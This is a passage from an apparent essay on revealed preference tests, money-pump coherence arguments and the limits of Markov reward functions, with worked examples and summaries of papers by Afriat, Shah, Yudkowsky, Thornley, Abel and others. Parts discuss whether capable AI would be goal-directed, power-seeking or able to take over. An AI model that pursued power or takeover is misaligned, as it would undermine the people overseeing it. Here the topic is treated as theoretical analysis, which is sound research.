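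We built this function from the purchases, just as Shah built the robot's function from its policy. Unlike Shah's construction, Afriat's can fail. No function of the permitted kind fits the two purchases in the table. A utility function written down afterwards can therefore be informative, provided that some behaviour would have made it impossible to write one.

The economist has to assume that more is better, which does not hold for someone who wants exactly one umbrella. The assumption also has to apply to the goods as the economist describes them.

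### How easy is it to pass?

A shopper can also satisfy GARP because she had little chance to violate it. If her income grows so quickly that each year she can afford everything she could have bought the year before, and her new purchases together cost more than she could have afforded then, her choices in any two years cannot conflict. Beatty and Crawford (2011) point out in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* that a good pass rate might therefore be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that almost any choices would pass.

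In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed comparing real shoppers with imaginary ones who choose at random. The power of a test is the share of random shoppers who fail it. Suppose that a random shopper spends 5 at each of the two sets of prices in the table, with every point on the budget line equally likely. She violates GARP only if she buys less than 5/3 units of the cheaper good both times. She could buy anything from 0 to 5 units, so the chance is 1/3 each time and 1/9 overall. A random shopper therefore passes eight times in nine, so passing is hardly any evidence that a real shopper is optimizing.

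Beatty and Crawford used the economist Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which is the share of actual choices that pass a test minus the share of possible choices that would pass. A shopper who passes the tea and coffee test scores 1 − 8/9 = 1/9, and one who fails scores −8/9. If we allow constant utility functions, every possible choice passes, so every shopper scores 1 − 1 = 0. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

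Both measures depend on a default distribution, a weakness they share with Yudkowsky's optimization score. A real person choosing carelessly might favour round numbers or even splits, and would then pass more or less often than a shopper who is equally likely to choose any point.

### An experiment with 25 budgets

Experimenters can make the test harder by choosing the budgets themselves. For *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each made 25 decisions online, dividing points between a blue and a red account. The exchange rate varied, so giving up one blue point might bring two red points in one round and half a point in another. After each decision, the computer picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted.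 At the end, the computer picked one round, and the participant received a euro for every four points earned in it.

Choi and colleagues measured consistency with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which is the largest fraction to which we can shrink every budget and leave no violations. The tea and coffee purchases score 0.8, because once each budget is cut from 5 to 4, the other bundle is no longer strictly cheaper. A score of 1 means that no budget needs to shrink.

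| | Participants | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,182 | 25,000 simulated |
| Average score | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| Share above 0.925 | More than half | About 5% |
| No violations at all | 269 (22.8%) | None |

Every random chooser violated GARP, so the test had a power of 1, compared with 1/9 for the two-purchase version. Choi and colleagues found that real people were much more consistent than random choosers, but more than three quarters of them violated GARP at least once. Whether they count as utility maximizers depends on how much inconsistency we tolerate. At a commonly suggested threshold of 0.95, 534 participants, or 45%, qualify.

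A perfect score does not guarantee sensible choices. Someone who always put every point in the blue account would score 1, because those choices maximize the number of blue points. But the accounts were equally likely to pay out, so in many rounds this person would be buying the more expensive points for no reason.

To catch such behaviour, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision, with the two accounts and their prices swapped, and ran the test on all 50 decisions. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. A choice to buy fewer of the cheaper points now conflicted with its own mirror image, as the two purchases of tea and coffee do. This test is stricter because it treats blue and red points as interchangeable, the reverse of fine individuation. That is justified here because the experimenters knew that the colours did not affect the odds.

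Among households with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, those whose finances were managed by someone who scored one standard deviation higher also had 15–19% more wealth on average. Choi and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions, although a correlation cannot show that consistency made anyone richer.

Later evidence counts against a single general ability. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, invited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China to make 22 decisions much like those in the Dutch study. They also had 24 months of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases. Consistency in the experiment was uncorrelated with consistency in the supermarket on any of the four indices they used. Another 302 customers divided budgets in three tasks, involving risk,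 other people's payoffs and food, and their consistency scores were moderately correlated across the tasks.

Chen and colleagues found that choices in the supermarket were more random than those in the experiment and varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Some of that apparent randomness may come from how the goods are described, since the analysis counts all meat as one good throughout the year. Someone who wants stew in January and cold cuts in July could look inconsistent without having changed her mind. Treating summer meat and winter meat as different goods might remove the inconsistency, but each division leaves fewer purchases to compare, and if we keep dividing, every shopper will eventually look consistent.

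## A trader who goes round in circles and the coherence arguments

So far, inconsistency has only meant that someone's choices don't fit a ranking. Herb's preferences among shares are circular, but nothing in the story shows that this harms him. Coherence arguments try to show that it would, by describing a sure loss that inconsistent preferences would lead someone to accept. They conclude that anyone who avoids such losses must have consistent preferences. The best-known example is the money pump, a series of trades that each look like an improvement to the person making them but together leave her with what she had at the start and less money.

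### Three cents for an apple

A trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. She will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one she prefers. She starts with an apple, and a seller makes her three offers.

| Offer | Why she accepts | Fruit afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cherry for her apple and a penny | She prefers cherries to apples | Cherry | 1 cent |
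| A banana for her cherry and a penny | She prefers bananas to cherries | Banana | 2 cents |
| An apple for her banana and a penny | She prefers apples to bananas | Apple | 3 cents |

If she had refused every offer, she would have the same apple and three more cents. A thousand rounds would cost her $30.

Yudkowsky tells the story with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls going round the circle a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy does strictly better. Three toppings can be ranked in six ways, and any of these rankings would prevent the loss, so the argument gives no reason to prefer pineapple to mushrooms.

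The trader can avoid going round in circles by thinking ahead, provided the seller leaves at her first refusal. She buys the cherry for a penny and then refuses the banana, because she can foresee that accepting it would lead to the apple, which she likes less than the cherry.

It fails if the seller makes three offers whatever she answers, each time offering the fruit she prefers to the one in her hand. She knows she will accept the last two offers, because each acceptance moves her final fruit one step further round the circle, to one she prefers, for another penny. So she will end up with a banana and two cents less if she refuses the first offer, or an apple and three cents less if she accepts it. She would pay a penny to have an apple instead of a banana, so she accepts and knowingly loses three cents.

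### From lost pennies to capable machines

Yudkowsky presents the money pump as one of many related results that link avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. Another of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who cares only about how many lives he saves. Robert can buy a dialysis machine that saves three lives for $100,000, or pay $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved two more lives and spent $900,000 less by doing the reverse. If no rearrangement of the budget would save more lives, Robert must be acting as if he had a fixed price for a life, apart from complications with purchases too large for his remaining budget. An observer can work out such a price from Robert's decisions even if he never thought of one.

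The same reasoning should apply to advanced AI. A very capable system would presumably notice and correct any habit that made it lose something for no gain. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so some mistakes would remain. But if the mistakes are too subtle for people to find, the system will look coherent to them, and it may make sense to treat it as maximizing expected utility. Shah objected to the argument people built on this inference, that expected utility maximizers are dangerous and so capable AI systems will be too.

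Both steps depend on an assumption about what the agent wants. Yudkowsky stipulates that Robert cares only about lives. In another example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and has 5 apples and 1 orange after three trades. Yudkowsky notes that this is a loss as long as apples have any positive value to her. Economists studying shoppers make the same assumption, that more is better.

### A trader who enjoys the trip

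A child who pays for a carousel ride gets off where she got on, and nobody thinks the operator has exploited her. Suppose the fruit trader enjoys her three swaps in the same way. She then ranks the history in which she makes them and pays three cents above the history in which she keeps her apple and her money, so refusing the seller would be the worse strategy.

Yudkowsky also repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone with circular preferences among San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Calling the time wasted assumes that the passenger doesn't enjoy the rides.

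The seller's profit therefore counts as a loss to the trader only if we treat the apple at the end as the same outcome as the apple at the beginning, with only the money changed. If outcomes are histories, they also differ because one contains three trades and the other contains none. Using the indicator function, we can describe any policy that prescribes one action in each situation as maximizing a utility function over histories, so requiring coherence over histories rules out none of these policies.

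Shah made the related point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that in a deterministic world, the axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem require only transitive preferences over outcomes. Continuity and independence concern lotteries, so they don't apply when the result of every choice is certain. Completeness is automatic if every choice counts as a preference.

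In a later comment, Shah used this to test the argument about AI. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in a deterministic world that it can predict perfectly. But in that world the theorem supplies little more than transitivity (a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and it would be very odd if we could infer from this that a system will take over the world. Shah suggested thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Listing preferences among ten outcomes pair by pair takes 45 comparisons, but a ranking needs only ten entries, and ten numbers are enough to describe preferences over every lottery on those outcomes.

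Bringing chance back helps less than one might expect. People with the preferences in Allais's example cannot be maximizing the expected value of any utility function over sums of money. But the history of a lottery also includes the offer that the person turned down. Suppose she values every prize at its dollar amount, except that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 counts as −1,000, because she would never forgive herself. The first lottery is then worth

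0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 2,399,

which is just below the certain 2,400. In the second choice, 33 tickets for $2,500 are worth 825, and 34 tickets for $2,400 are worth 816. Both of her choices now maximize expected utility. The regret may be quite genuine, but the theorem would accept the number −1,000 even if she felt none.

### Deciding what counts as an outcome

Many of Shah's critics accept his construction but dispute its relevance. One argued that the appeal to histories works less well if we know everything a system would do in situations that did not arise, and that we can often find this out in practice. Shah agreed that expected utility maximization is then no longer an empty description, but thought his conclusion about AI risk still held.

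The trader's policy alone cannot show that she lacks a consistent ranking of histories, since some function over histories fits any deterministic policy. To test for one, we would have to ask her to choose between whole histories: three trades or none, none or one, and one or three. If her answers formed a cycle, no ranking of those histories would fit them. But a trader who loved trading in circles could easily answer consistently, so passing this test would not show that she cares about fruit.

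Another objection is that Yudkowsky never had such peculiar preferences in mind. His examples concern pizza, fruit and lives, and a money pump does harm someone who cares about outcomes like these. Shah replied that the theorem applies to any set of outcomes, so restricting it to ordinary ones is an extra assumption based on intuition rather than mathematics. He doubted that even restricting outcomes to states of the world would be enough, unless the states were very coarse and recorded only the features people care about.

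If the trader's world contains a clock, an apple at noon is a different outcome from an apple at 11:55. We can show that she is going in circles only if we ignore the time and record just which fruit she has and how much money she has left.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined the disagreement in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but that the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. In a note added later, Ngo expressed doubt about the two definitions the analysis relied on, but stood by its overall argument. Although Ngo agreed with Shah, Ngo also had trouble finding a definition of coherence that was neither too loose nor too strict.

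A defender of the coherence arguments explained where the restriction to ordinary outcomes might come from. With people, we know much of what they want from introspection and from what they tell us. With an advanced AI system, we can assume that it is useful for certain tasks and copes with a wide range of obstacles, which excludes many strange goals. Coherence arguments are used only after that, to justify describing the system with probabilities and utilities. This order is sensible, but it means that the claim about goals comes from what we know about the system's usefulness.

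### Agents that already have goals

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy defended a similar reading in a review of Shah's post. She agreed that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behaviour but doubted that Yudkowsky had said they did. As she understood him, the argument assumes an agent with goals and shows that expected utility is the right mathematical model for it. A trader who wants fruit and money should not have circular preferences about them, but the argument does not establish that she wants them.

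On this reading the argument is much harder to attack but proves less. Kosoy herself accepted that calling goal-directed agents expected utility maximizers is vacuous without further constraints, and thought the right response was to look for better assumptions. Shah answered that it hardly mattered whether anyone had made the stronger claim, since readers were coming away believing it.

They also disagreed about whether to build AI without goals. Kosoy argued that protecting people from dangerous AI would require sophisticated long-term plans, and that the ability to produce such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah replied that an AI system with no goals of its own could find good plans for people to carry out, as Google Maps finds routes. Kosoy did not think the example applied to a system that has to build its own model of the world.

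Others thought Shah asked for too much by asking for a proof. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence arguments give some systems a reason to change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes the same argument. It says that advanced AI need not be coherent or goal-directed, but that some pressure toward both is to be expected if a system is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with. For example, a trader who cares a little about money may notice that trading in circles loses her money, and change her habits. She will then be better at keeping money and will look more like someone whose goal is to have it. The twitching robot is under no such pressure because it has nothing to lose.

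Part of this disagreement was about the word "imply". In ordinary English, evidence can imply a conclusion by making it more likely, while in logic the conclusion has to follow. Someone in the discussion suggested that Shah use "entail" in his title to make clear that he meant the logical sense, and the title now has that word.

Grace's argument still needs a way to tell which systems start with weak preferences. She suggested looking for actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. A critic objected that this means inferring preferences from behaviour, which brings back Shah's problem. The objection is fair if we can choose any outcome that fits the behaviour, but it is weaker if we have to name the outcome first. For example, a trader who prefers to have money should also walk further for a cheaper apple, and we can check whether she does.

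The pressure also doesn't determine how she will change. She could break the circle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and her favourite fruit would depend on which one she reversed. She could also keep all three preferences and treat trading as a hobby.

### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the arguments on different grounds, claiming that there are no coherence theorems. He examined the theorems people had cited as proof that agents who do not maximize expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, and concluded that none of them proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, takes completeness as an axiom, so it cannot show that someone with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

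Suppose a second trader has no preference between an apple and a banana, and still has none when a penny is added to the apple, although she prefers the apple with a penny to the apple alone. Her preferences have a gap, because if she were indifferent between the two fruits, the added penny would make her prefer the apple. A seller might persuade her to swap the apple and penny for the banana, and then the banana for the apple alone, leaving her a penny worse off.

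She can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After trading the apple and the penny for the banana, she refuses to trade the banana for the plain apple. She avoids the loss even though her preferences are still incomplete. Thornley also argued that money pumps against circular preferences themselves assume completeness, so they cannot be used to defend transitivity without a separate defence of completeness.

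This affects how much coherence rules out. If a preference is more than a choice, completeness rules out some possible agents, but we then need a reason to expect capable agents to have complete preferences. Defining utility over histories blurs the distinction again. The second trader's rule depends on what she has turned down before, so a utility function over histories can fit her behaviour even though her preferences have a gap.

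The main reply to Thornley is that gaps can leave a trader worse off on average even when they never cause a sure loss. Suppose a coin flip determines which fruit the second trader receives. If it lands heads, she gets an apple, and a seller offers her a banana for it. If it lands tails, she gets a banana, and the seller offers her an apple and a penny for it.

| What she does | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
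| Refuses both swaps | Apple | Banana |
| Commits in advance to accept both | Banana | Apple and a penny |

Whether or not she commits to both swaps, she has an even chance of a banana. If she commits, the other possible outcome is an apple with a penny instead of a plain apple, which she prefers. But someone who always makes these swaps acts as if she ranked a banana between a plain apple and an apple with a penny, so her choices no longer show a gap in her preferences.

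Thornley called a result of this kind interesting in its own right but denied that it rescues the coherence arguments. It shows that someone planning ahead could improve the trader's prospects by completing her preferences, but not that she must act like an expected utility maximizer to avoid dominated strategies. That seems right, although a designer who cares about average results still has a reason to complete her preferences.

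### What training removes

The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments under Shah's post. One commenter described the money pump with apples, bananas and cherries and complained that Shah had missed its point. The commenter argued that almost any training environment that scores later outcomes will penalize strategies that go round in circles, as evolution does in animals. Training would remove a preference for circular histories, even though one can imagine an AI system that places infinite value on them. The commenter cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of this in practice. However, *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) criticizes how people have applied a related idea to the same attack, namely that very different goals lead to similar behaviour, such as seeking power.

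Suppose we train the fruit trader by giving her one point for every cent she has when the market closes. She loses three points on each trip round the circle, so training will favour refusing the seller. If we gave her one point per swap instead, the same training method would teach her to keep going round until her money ran out. Training removes the circles in the first case because we chose to reward what she has at the end.

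Another commenter replied that this was the premise Shah had said was missing. The argument for dangerous AI needs a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes, and then an argument that caring about outcomes leads to dangerous behaviour. Developers do train AI systems on outcomes, which is a good reason to think the systems will care about them. But high competence alone is not enough, since a system could be extremely good at satisfying a desire to ignore the future and act at random. The second commenter also expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but treated this as a prediction about how people will build them and saw no theorem that guarantees it.

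We could avoid the extra premise by defining "coherent" as "effective at bringing about future outcomes". A coherent agent would then be goal-directed, but one participant pointed out that this argument is partly circular because the definition already includes the conclusion.

The training argument is probably a better reason than the money pump to expect AI systems with recognizable goals, because it depends on what developers reward. For the same reason, it covers only the losses that the reward penalizes in situations that arise during training. If every swap in the trader's training costs a penny, she may learn to turn down all swaps, or only those she has to pay for. In the second case, she will still go round in circles whenever the seller lets her swap for free.

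## A grid world and a feedback controller that no simple objective explains

Developers who reward a trader for the cents she has at closing time have chosen her target before her training starts. A weaker commitment is to fix only the form of the objective in advance. Economists do this when they assume that more is better, which already rules out some purchases. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards by trial and error, the usual restriction is that rewards cannot depend on the past.

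### Rewards without memory

The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward received after t steps count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy from a given state is its expected total discounted reward, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. A Markov reward function depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state.

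Suppose a robot moves up, down, left or right on a 3-by-3 grid, and its policy assigns one direction to each of the nine cells. We could choose the directions by rolling dice. For each such policy, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a reward function that makes it optimal. The function is the penalty version of the twitching robot's, with 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. Its table is much shorter, because 36 entries are enough however long the robot runs.

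The restriction does have some effect on policies that depend on history. Suppose a robot alternates between twitching left and twitching right in a world with only one state. If one direction earns more reward than the other, a robot that always twitches in that direction does better. If both earn the same, the alternating robot is optimal, but so is every other robot. A Markov reward function can therefore make this robot optimal only by making all behavior optimal, as a constant utility function does.

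### Always going the same way

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who can tell a learner, Bob, what she wants only through a Markov reward function. She can always get one particular policy this way, but she may care about more than that. She might want every policy in an acceptable set to be optimal and all others to be worse. She might rank policies as great, good or to be avoided. Or she might rank trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length, because she wants Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or at least get partway there within twenty. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds of task includes instances that no Markov reward function can express.

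In one example, Alice tells Bob to always go the same way on a grid. Four policies satisfy this instruction: always up, always down, always left and always right. Alice doesn't mind which one Bob picks, so all four should be optimal and every other policy should be worse. Suppose that always going left and always going right are both optimal from every cell, and let V(s) be the highest value Bob can get from cell s.

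1. Always going left is optimal, so going left from s and then continuing optimally is worth V(s).
2. Always going right is optimal, so going right from s and then continuing optimally is also worth V(s).
3. Whichever of the two directions Bob takes in a cell, he loses nothing at that step, and a series of steps that each lose nothing cannot add up to a loss.

Any policy that goes left in some cells and right in others is therefore optimal too. One such policy goes right in the left-hand cell of a row and left in the middle cell, so Bob moves back and forth between them forever. If all four directions are optimal in every cell, then all 4⁹ = 262,144 policies on the 3-by-3 grid are optimal, and Alice has told Bob nothing about which one to follow.

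The proof assumes that Bob has to do well from every cell. If he always starts in the centre, each direction takes him through different cells, so his position shows which way he set off, and Alice can penalize him for changing direction in any of them. Alice would get the behaviour she wants, although not in the strict sense that Abel and colleagues require. Policies that differ only in cells Bob never visits have the same value from his starting cell, so no reward function can rank one above the other.

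A smaller example, which Abel and colleagues give in abstract form, covers all three kinds of task. Bob passes through a kitchen and then a hall, and Alice wants him to leave exactly one of the two lamps on. The state records only which room he is in. Let a and b be the rewards for leaving the kitchen lamp on and off, and c and d the rewards for leaving the hall lamp on and off, after discounting.

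| Kitchen lamp | Hall lamp | Total reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | a + d | Yes |
| Off | On | b + c | Yes |
| On | On | a + c | No |
| Off | Off | b + d | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable totals cannot both be higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice chooses.

If Alice is happy as long as at least one lamp is on, she can give one point for each lamp that is on. The acceptable outcomes then earn 2, 1 and 1, and leaving both lamps off earns 0. But she cannot give the three acceptable outcomes the same reward and the fourth a lower one, because each lamp would then have to earn the same on as off, which makes all four equal. How much a Markov reward function can express therefore depends partly on whether all acceptable policies must earn the same reward.

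### A test that some tasks fail

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward function exists. For any policy, we can calculate how often it is expected to take each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. The policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the corresponding frequency. The frequencies do not depend on the rewards, so "this policy is better than that one" becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can then either find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist.

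The program looks for the largest gap by which the acceptable policies can beat the others. The gap has to be positive, since otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would pass. The program only has to compare the acceptable policies with their unacceptable neighbours, where neighbours are policies that differ in exactly one state. This is enough because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, with each change an improvement. The last unacceptable policy before such a path enters the acceptable set is a neighbour of an acceptable one, so if the acceptable policies beat all these neighbours, they beat every other unacceptable policy too. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbours.

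This procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning that the computation it needs grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger. But it only works if rewards can take any value. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, for example, deciding whether a reward function can express a given ranking of policies is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

Like Afriat's construction for shoppers, the program builds an objective to fit behaviour already specified, and it can fail. A Markov reward function can fit any single policy, but Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones only if it contains every combination of the actions that are optimal in each state. Two deterministic policies can therefore be the only optimal ones exactly when they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions, the program should succeed for 324 of the 3,240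 possible pairs, or one in ten. Among sets of any size, it should succeed for only 2,401 of about 2.4 × 10²⁴.

Abel and colleagues ran their program on random tasks, drawing 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. The default setting had four states, three actions and two acceptable policies, and they varied six features of the task or the environment. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward function could express. The share of sets that a reward function could express fell as the sets grew and as the acceptable policies became less alike. We would expect this if a reward that makes policies differing in several states optimal also makes all their mixtures optimal. They caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

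They also tested a reward function that the program had produced. Bob had to cross a 4-by-3 grid containing a wall, a goal and a fire, and he slipped sideways on 35% of his moves. Alice accepted only two policies, both so cautious that near the fire they relied on slips to make progress. With the program's reward function, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies in 50 runs of 250 episodes each. With the usual reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire, the learned policies came close to Alice's two on average but did not fully match them, because that reward favours different behaviour.

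The test is harder to pass if one reward function has to work in several environments. Suppose Bob moves between two rooms that each have the same two buttons, and he always presses the first button in the first room and the second button in the second room. In one building, the first button keeps him where he is and the second moves him to the other room. He ends up in the first room, and a reward for being there explains his policy. In another building, the buttons have the opposite effects, so he ends up in the second room. No reward that depends only on the room fits his policy in both buildings, but a reward for pressing the button that matches the room does. Rewiring the buttons can therefore show whether Bob wants to be in a particular room or just follows a rule about buttons.

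### Several goals, risk and staying able to return

Skalse and Abate argue that Alice should rank all policies instead of naming the best ones. Bob will rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward function must also correctly rank the imperfect ones he finds. They show that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of three familiar kinds by this stricter standard.

In the first, Alice has several goals. For example, she may want Bob to gather food and water and to make the smaller of the two totals as large as possible, so what he should gather next depends on what he already has. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can combine several others only as a weighted sum, so it cannot express this goal except in degenerate cases. It also cannot put one goal strictly before another.

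The second kind involves caution. Alice may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or none, although the gamble averages 5.5 points. Decision theorists represent this by applying a function such as the logarithm to the total, so that each further point matters less. But if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov reward functions rank all possible trajectories the same way, their totals differ only in zero point and unit. So no Markov reward function can have totals that are the logarithms of another's.

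Finally, Alice may want Bob to always be able to return to where he started, even if he never does. In a particular environment, she can identify the states from which he could not return and penalize him for entering them. But those states differ between environments, and no single Markov reward function expresses the instruction in every environment.

A person who balances two goals or avoids gambles is an optimizer by any ordinary standard. Requiring a Markov reward function that ranks every policy correctly therefore excludes many sensible targets, such as these, along with the contrived ones.

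### A fifth axiom

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing expected total reward captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it holds. They start from preferences over histories and over lotteries among histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they have a utility function u, and the hypothesis follows immediately as long as rewards may depend on history. The reward for a step is simply the utility it adds:

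reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

If the empty history has a utility of zero, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The formula works for any u, so this version of the hypothesis adds nothing to the four axioms.

For a Markov reward function, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible continuations, and let tA be the history in which step t comes first and A follows. For each step t, the axiom requires a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 that makes these two lotteries equally good:

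- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are even chances. The axiom then means that if one of the two continuations has to wait until after step t, the agent does not care which. For any value of γ(t), setting the expected utilities of the lotteries equal and rearranging gives

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

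An earlier step can therefore shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but cannot reverse it. If B is the empty history, the equation becomes u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the utility of step t alone. This is the formula for a discounted total of Markov rewards, with a discount that may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences have such a representation if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and formalized the proof in the proof checker Lean.

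Alice could not express her wish about the lamps because it violates the fifth axiom. She prefers the hall lamp off if the kitchen lamp is on, and on if the kitchen lamp is off, so the earlier step reverses her preference. Similarly, returning a book is better than keeping it if you promised to give it back, but probably not if it was a present. The fifth axiom therefore marks the limits of a convenient form of objective, but is not a plausible requirement of rationality for histories described this way.

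Other goals violate the original four axioms. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping the expected number of scratches to at most one. A fast route delivers ten parcels but causes two scratches, while a slow route delivers four parcels and causes none, so the robot should take the slow route. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot goes out. The fast route then delivers five parcels and causes one scratch on average, so the robot should take it. Adding the same chance of staying home to both options reverses the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can also violate continuity.

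### Giving the reward a memory

The usual remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that has to find equipment, mine gold or platinum, and take the ore to a market while avoiding traps. In the version without random prices, gold earns 1 and platinum 1.1. If the state is only the robot's position, this reward is not Markov, because reaching the market earns 1, 1.1 or nothing depending on what the robot did before.

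A reward machine keeps track of such events. In this example it has five nodes: nothing found yet, equipment found, carrying gold, carrying platinum, and finished. If we define the state as the robot's position together with the current node, the reward is Markov again and standard learning algorithms work. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove took a similar approach earlier in *Rewarding Behaviors*. They wrote rewards in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and gave an algorithm that adds the necessary memory to the state.

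The same remedy works on the 3-by-3 grid. Alice adds a memory with five possible values, one for "no move yet" and one for each direction. She then penalizes any move that differs from the direction in memory. There are now 45 states instead of nine, and Bob does best by choosing any direction and sticking to it. The lamp example only needs a memory of whether the kitchen lamp is on. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of repair in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, and Bowling and colleagues credit it with resolving examples like the lamps.

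But if the memory records the complete history, the original problem returns, as it did when we gave the twitching robot a recorder. Every history is then a separate state, so the penalty function counts as a Markov reward and makes any deterministic policy uniquely optimal, if we require the policy to do well from every state. A rule that rewards can't depend on the past therefore excludes nothing until we specify what the current state can include.

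Limiting the size of the memory keeps some of the restriction. In a world where nothing happens except twitches, two nodes are enough to reward a robot for alternating left and right forever. A machine with 100 nodes can reward much more complicated patterns, but a robot whose policy depends only on the current node must start repeating itself within 100 steps, so it can produce at most 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 300 twitches, so fewer than one in 10⁵⁸ of them could be the unique optimum for a machine of this size.

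Designers can also use a failed test to improve their description of the state. A 2022 summary, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggests running the linear program to detect when that description may leave out something the task requires. This is sensible for Alice, who knows what she wants. An observer who adds memory to the description whenever Bob's behaviour fails the test has less justification, unless the added memory also predicts what Bob will do elsewhere. Without such predictions, the observer is like someone who splits Herb's options whenever his preferences form a circle.

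*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward functions to sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho hold that a reward function gets its meaning from the preferences over policies it expresses, so two functions with different numbers can mean the same thing. Markov rewards are then one of many languages for goals. Others, such as constraints, strict priorities and programs that calculate rewards, can express more, but Markov rewards make it easy to calculate good policies.

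Abel and Ho also restate the 2021 theorem informally, as if every finite environment had a task that Markov rewards cannot express. That is too strong, because in a world with one state, Alice can make any set of actions optimal by giving them all the same high reward. But their comparison helps restate the objection that everything optimizes something, which concerns languages that can express any behaviour.

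### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

We can go further and fix the reward function before looking at the policy. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an optimal policy then reveals about its environment. In their model, reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. The environment's transition probabilities are unknown, and all possible values are treated as equally likely.

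An environment with n states and m actions has mⁿ deterministic policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in one state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of those environments, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

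For four states and three actions, this is about 6.3 bits. Someone who chose a policy without knowing anything about the environment would have a 1 in 81 chance of choosing the optimal one. If instead we choose the reward function after seeing the policy and let it depend on actions, every policy is optimal in every environment, so optimality conveys no information.

The exact figure depends on the assumption that each action is equally likely to have any given effect, which is unrealistic for a robot with a "forward" button. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about how a system stores the information. A lookup table copied from a good planner contains as many bits as the planner's policy.

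### When is a feedback controller optimal?

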